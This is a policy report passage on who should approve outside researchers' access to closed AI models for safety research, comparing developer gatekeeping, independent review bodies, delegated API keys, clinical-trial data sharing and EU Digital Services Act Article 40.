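When numbers are small, readers can learn more by comparing how different companies treated the same proposal. Vivli's list includes one such case, a study of who responds to antidepressants. Pfizer refused to share data from 16 trials, saying the project was commercial or litigious and outside its policy. GlaxoSmithKline refused to share data from nine because the study competed with the company's own publication plans. Researchers could likewise send the same red-teaming proposal to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A company that refused a study its competitors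 had approved would be under more pressure to explain why, though it might have a good reason, such as a tighter budget or a riskier model.

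## Independent bodies that approve access

Even if a developer publishes its refusals and hears appeals fairly, it still decides who may study its product. An independent body would make some or all of these decisions instead. Its reviewers would have no product to protect, so their refusals would be much weaker evidence of suppression. The developer would benefit too, because it would be harder to accuse of picking friendly researchers.

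Selection effects would remain even if an independent body approved access. In the invented example of the chatbot that gave unsafe advice late in long conversations, a university committee might also prefer single-question studies because they are cheaper and easier to review. The approved studies would then miss the flaw as often as they did under the developer. But the committee's preferences would help the developer only by accident, while the developer's own reviewers always have a reason to prefer studies that find few problems.

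### The four powers over a study

Controlling access involves four separate powers: choosing the researchers, setting the conditions of the study, turning on access, and reviewing what the researchers publish. A developer that keeps even one of these powers can still block a study.

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a new chatbot encourages delusions. The study needs 5,000 long simulated conversations with one fixed version of the model, plus the model's raw reasoning. A university board approves the study.

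| Power the developer keeps | How it could still block the study |
|---|---|
| Choosing researchers | Overrule the board and reject the psychologist |
| Setting conditions | Allow only 50 conversations, or withhold the raw reasoning |
| Switching access on | Open the account five months late, after replacing the model |
| Reviewing publications | Redact the conversations that support the main finding |

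A developer could also have a large effect while using each power sparingly. If it let 80% of critical studies through at each of the four stages, only about 41% would reach publication. Meta's 2020 election studies had a similar split of powers. The academics controlled their papers, but Meta limited which experiments they could run.

The power to switch access on is the hardest to transfer, because a closed model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents. Adan and colleagues distinguish authority over the design of an evaluation from authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it depends on. They found that even among government institutes trying to share the work, an institute often has one without the other. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to the reports, the institutes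 leading the exercise, Singapore's and the UK's, ran those tasks. Their instruments also scored the results. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, the last of which Kenya's staff had worked on.

Lack of money doesn't fully explain this division, since Canada's institute has no documented role in running models either. The records don't show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role, but they do show that a participant can have a real say in what to test and still depend on others to run the tests. An independent body that approves studies of closed models would be in the same position unless it could make the developer act, through a contract with deadlines or a law with penalties.

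### Three proposals for AI

In 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich of Stanford University proposed a review board for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many products. A developer would announce which models it was opening to research and which subjects it considered most important. Researchers would describe their study, the access it required, and how they would manage the risks. The board would review each proposal and make a recommendation, but the developer would make the final decision and provide access.

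The board would therefore influence the choice of researchers but not control it. That influence could still be useful if the board could publish its recommendations, because a developer would find it harder to explain rejecting a study that a panel of respected scientists had recommended than rejecting one in private.

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager, examines what access different kinds of research require and finds that an ordinary API often provides too little. It proposes a separate research API that could give approved researchers stable versions of a model, more detailed outputs and the ability to train the model further. Someone outside the company would review applications. If the developer built these tools once for everyone, it would have less opportunity to bargain over how much access to give each time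 somebody proposed a study it didn't welcome.

In their 2024 safe harbor paper, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers let universities, government bodies and civil society groups decide which researchers get access. Each organization would receive API keys and give them to researchers it had vetted. The developer could trace every request to the organization that gave out the key, and that organization would be responsible for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which already distributes credits donated by AI developers.

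This plan suits researchers who need ordinary access without fear of a ban. But a key doesn't expose the model's internals, and the developer can still disable the key. The plan therefore works only alongside a technical safe harbor, in which filters send suspicious traffic from these keys to the issuing organization before anyone loses access.

Being held responsible for misuse could also make the organizations too cautious. Suppose a university supports 40 projects with its keys, and the developer would cancel every key after one serious incident. If a proposed study of weapons advice had a 5% chance of causing such an incident, approving it would mean an expected loss of two existing projects. The university would reasonably refuse unless it thought the new study was worth more than two of the others. Giving each project its own key would help if the developer agreed to cancel only the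 misused key.

A company can give up much more control over access than these proposals require, as the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project shows for clinical trials. In 2011 the medical device company Medtronic agreed to give Yale its trial data on a bone-growth product used in spinal surgery. Yale, not Medtronic, chose two outside teams to analyze the data, and in 2013 they reported that the product had little or no advantage over an ordinary bone graft. Johnson & Johnson then gave the project the final say over requests for data from its drug trials. The company still funds the work and prepares the data, so the project isn't fully independent, but researchers don't need the company's approval to use the data. Trial data is easier to share than access to a closed model because the company can prepare a fixed set of records for analysis in a secure environment.

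### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

All of these arrangements depend on a company agreeing to take part. The European Union has made one kind of access compulsory, though it wrote the rules for online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to give data to researchers. Before the law, researchers depended on whatever the platforms volunteered, according to the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

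The strongest right, in Article 40(4), covers non-public data, such as internal records of how a platform recommends posts. Only vetted researchers can use this right. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, they must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and explain why they need it and for how long. They must also belong to a research organization and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, or how well a platform reduces those risks.

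Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. Researchers can apply to the one in their own country for an initial assessment, but the regulator in the country where the platform is established makes the decision. For most of the big platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. If the deciding regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.

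The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, but only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that providing it would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, such as different data or a more secure way of viewing it. The regulator has 15 days to decide. A platform that disagrees can ask for mediation, but it can't refuse.

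The law thus takes the choice of researchers away from the platform and gives the regulator the final decision on conditions. The platform still has to provide the access, and the European Commission can penalize it if it doesn't. The duty to publish also makes it harder to suppress results. In principle, the law addresses all four powers better than any voluntary scheme for AI does.

Vetted researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act had produced very little by the autumn of 2026. Applications opened on October 28, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19 and were assessing them. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on September 16 that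 regulators had not approved any.

Weller's account is probably right, although a report from the same month, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), seems to contradict it. That report says the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results. But AlgorithmWatch's own *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* says only that the group was requesting access.

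*If at first you don't succeed* (DSA Observatory, 2026) describes a failed application for TikTok data, which a team of researchers submitted through the Dutch regulator on the first day. Two of them had taken part in a pilot that discussed how Article 40 should work, so the team was better prepared than most applicants. On February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days, the Irish regulator told them they had failed five of the seven criteria. Among other things, they had not proved their status or said enough about their independence from commercial interests.

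These look more like paperwork problems than objections to the research, and applicants will presumably learn what the regulator expects. Nothing suggests that the regulator was protecting TikTok. But the team still had no access to the data, just as if TikTok had refused the request.

Platforms still handle applications for public data themselves under Article 40(12). Bruns reports from another talk that X has rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three-quarters. The applicants may have differed, but a gap that large suggests that the companies apply the same law very differently. The Commission later fined X. Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026) reports that on July 16 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave it six months to carry it out. Researchers may therefore have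 to wait until January 2027 for access that the law has entitled them to since 2023.

### Whether Article 40 reaches AI models

Article 40 will soon apply to ChatGPT, at least in part. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first time it had placed an AI chatbot under the DSA's strictest rules, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The Commission gave OpenAI four months to comply, so vetted researchers should be able to request its data from January 2027.

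The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that ordinary chat, which doesn't always search the web, may or may not fall under the same duties. They see a case for treating it as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If the Commission disagrees, a researcher could ask for data on which news sites ChatGPT cites before an election, but might have no right to data on how it answers a suicidal teenager when it doesn't search the web.

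Even a broad reading of Article 40 would leave out much of the research that safety testers want to do. The article gives researchers data about a service, but it doesn't entitle them to a version of the model with fewer safeguards or let them train the model further. A model that OpenAI uses only inside the company has no users in the EU, so the law wouldn't apply to it. The designation also doesn't cover Anthropic's Claude.

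The right to public data may also be less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, because most of a chatbot's answers aren't public. Article 40(12) doesn't clearly protect someone who generates new answers by sending prompts the usage policy forbids.

Article 40 could still help researchers study questions about usage, for which OpenAI's Economic Research Exchange now controls access to data. For example, a study of whether ChatGPT's search results spread false claims about vaccines might qualify as research on a systemic risk to public health. OpenAI could object on grounds of trade secrets or security, but an Irish regulator would rule on the objection.

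### Who appoints and pays the gatekeeper

A developer that chooses who approves access may still control access indirectly. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, under their own plan, companies might work with only a few organizations or exclude the more critical ones. They want NAIRR to help draw up the list of partners, as it would for their appeals process. That would be an improvement, but NAIRR relies partly on credits that developers donate, and a developer unhappy with the list could give less.

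*Key Institutional Considerations* addresses this problem for independent verification organizations, its term for licensed bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set standards. The paper warns against repeating the history of credit ratings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An AI developer that hires its own evaluator could shop around in the same way.

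The paper proposes dividing the work among several bodies. One would decide which organizations qualify as evaluators. A separately governed fund would collect compulsory fees from AI companies and assign an evaluator to each job. It would pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages, regardless of the findings. A company could object to its evaluator only by documenting a conflict of interest or lack of relevant skills.

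If the company withheld information, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by hiding information. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, which presumably wants more independent evaluation, but the argument about incentives doesn't depend on their being disinterested.

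Compulsory fees matter because separate legal status alone doesn't make a body independent. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, and Meta cannot dismiss a member without the trustees' consent. But the board needs further money from Meta to continue. It can safely oppose the company over one post, but a long campaign against Meta's interests might put the board's future at risk. The US board that oversees the auditors of public companies is more secure because the law requires those companies to fund it.

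A gatekeeper can also come to share a company's outlook without owing it anything. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites a warning from the Center for Democracy & Technology that many evaluators move in the same social circles as developers' staff and think about AI risk in similar ways. Such reviewers might approve plenty of studies of catastrophic risks but see little value in a study of how a chatbot treats people with disabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. That would limit the most obvious conflicts of interest, but getting a wider range of views would also require reviewers from outside the field, including people from the places and groups that a study concerns.

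US legislators have begun to act on audits but not on research access. A California law of September 2026 lets the state recognize qualified verification organizations but doesn't require any developer to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. Neither law gives scientists a right to pursue their own questions. Under the system in *Key Institutional Considerations*, lawmakers would decide which risks need checking, so a researcher who suspected a problem lawmakers hadn't considered would still need another way to get access.

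### Researchers without a large institution

Independent bodies may favor established universities even more than developers do. According to Bruns's account of Weller's talk, an applicant under Article 40(4) must belong to a research organization and have a data management plan, a privacy risk assessment, and security that meets international standards. Someone comparing three platforms has to apply three times. A large university has lawyers and security staff to handle these applications, while an artist like Reid Southen has no such staff and doesn't belong to a research organization.

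Some of these demands are reasonable for private data about millions of people, but much less so for a researcher who wants to send prompts to a chatbot without losing the account. In that case, the approving body could ask for little more than a name and a research plan, and save stricter checks for studies that need people's conversations or a model without safeguards. Public bodies could also run shared secure computing environments so that a group of three people wouldn't have to build its own.

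Several approving bodies would be better than one. If a single national body approves all access and dislikes a researcher's method, the researcher has nowhere else to apply. With twenty universities and nonprofits approving access, a good but unusual proposal has a fair chance of finding a sponsor. But a dishonest applicant can also apply to one after another, so the organizations would need to tell each other about applicants they had refused for safety reasons.

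### Delay

Eighty working days is almost four months. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so a developer could replace a model twice while a researcher waited that long for permission to study it.

Developers aren't necessarily faster than independent bodies at approving access. Applicants for OpenAI's research credits can wait about four months. At CSDR, a service for sharing clinical trial data, the initial checks by sponsors and funders took longer than the independent panel's review for proposals submitted in 2021.

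A body that approves access can avoid most of the delay by vetting researchers in advance. Under the delegated-key plan, a university would check a researcher once and could then approve a new test within days of a model's release. Under Article 40, the European procedure, each request gets a full review because each involves different private data. If a body approving access to AI models copied this procedure for every red-teaming study, it would probably do more harm than good.

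### Mistaken approvals

An outside body may also approve someone it shouldn't. A committee of professors might not realize that a series of harmless-looking questions would together reveal how to make a toxin. The developer knows more about its model's abilities and can see the applicant's earlier requests. If the committee is wrong, people outside the university could be harmed, and the developer would probably get much of the blame for a decision it didn't make.

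The developer should be able to tell the gatekeeper what it knows and object to a particular study. Article 40 offers a good model. It sets a short deadline, limits the grounds for objection, requires the objector to suggest an alternative, and leaves the decision to someone else. A developer could validly object that an applicant's account had been used to ask how to culture anthrax, but not that the study would be bad for its reputation.

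The gatekeeper can also limit the damage from its own mistakes. It could start an unfamiliar researcher on less dangerous tests, or require the riskiest tests to be supervised on the developer's premises. It can also withdraw approval, as the Irish regulator can if a researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to Mondaq. Withdrawing approval works better for a long study of user data than for dangerous instructions, which a person needs to see only once. For tests involving biological or chemical weapons, it would be sensible to approve only a few specialist teams, perhaps through a government institute that can check their backgrounds.

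An independent body could become too strict because it fears being publicly blamed for approving a study that ends in disaster, while nobody will blame it for a flaw that went undiscovered because it turned a researcher away. It should have to give written reasons for its refusals and publish how many it makes, just as a developer should.

The developer would also need the power to cut off access in an emergency, before any committee could meet. To keep this from becoming a veto, the agreement could require the developer to send its evidence to the gatekeeper within, say, 48 hours. If the gatekeeper wasn't persuaded, the developer would have to restore the researcher's account and extend the study to make up for the lost time.
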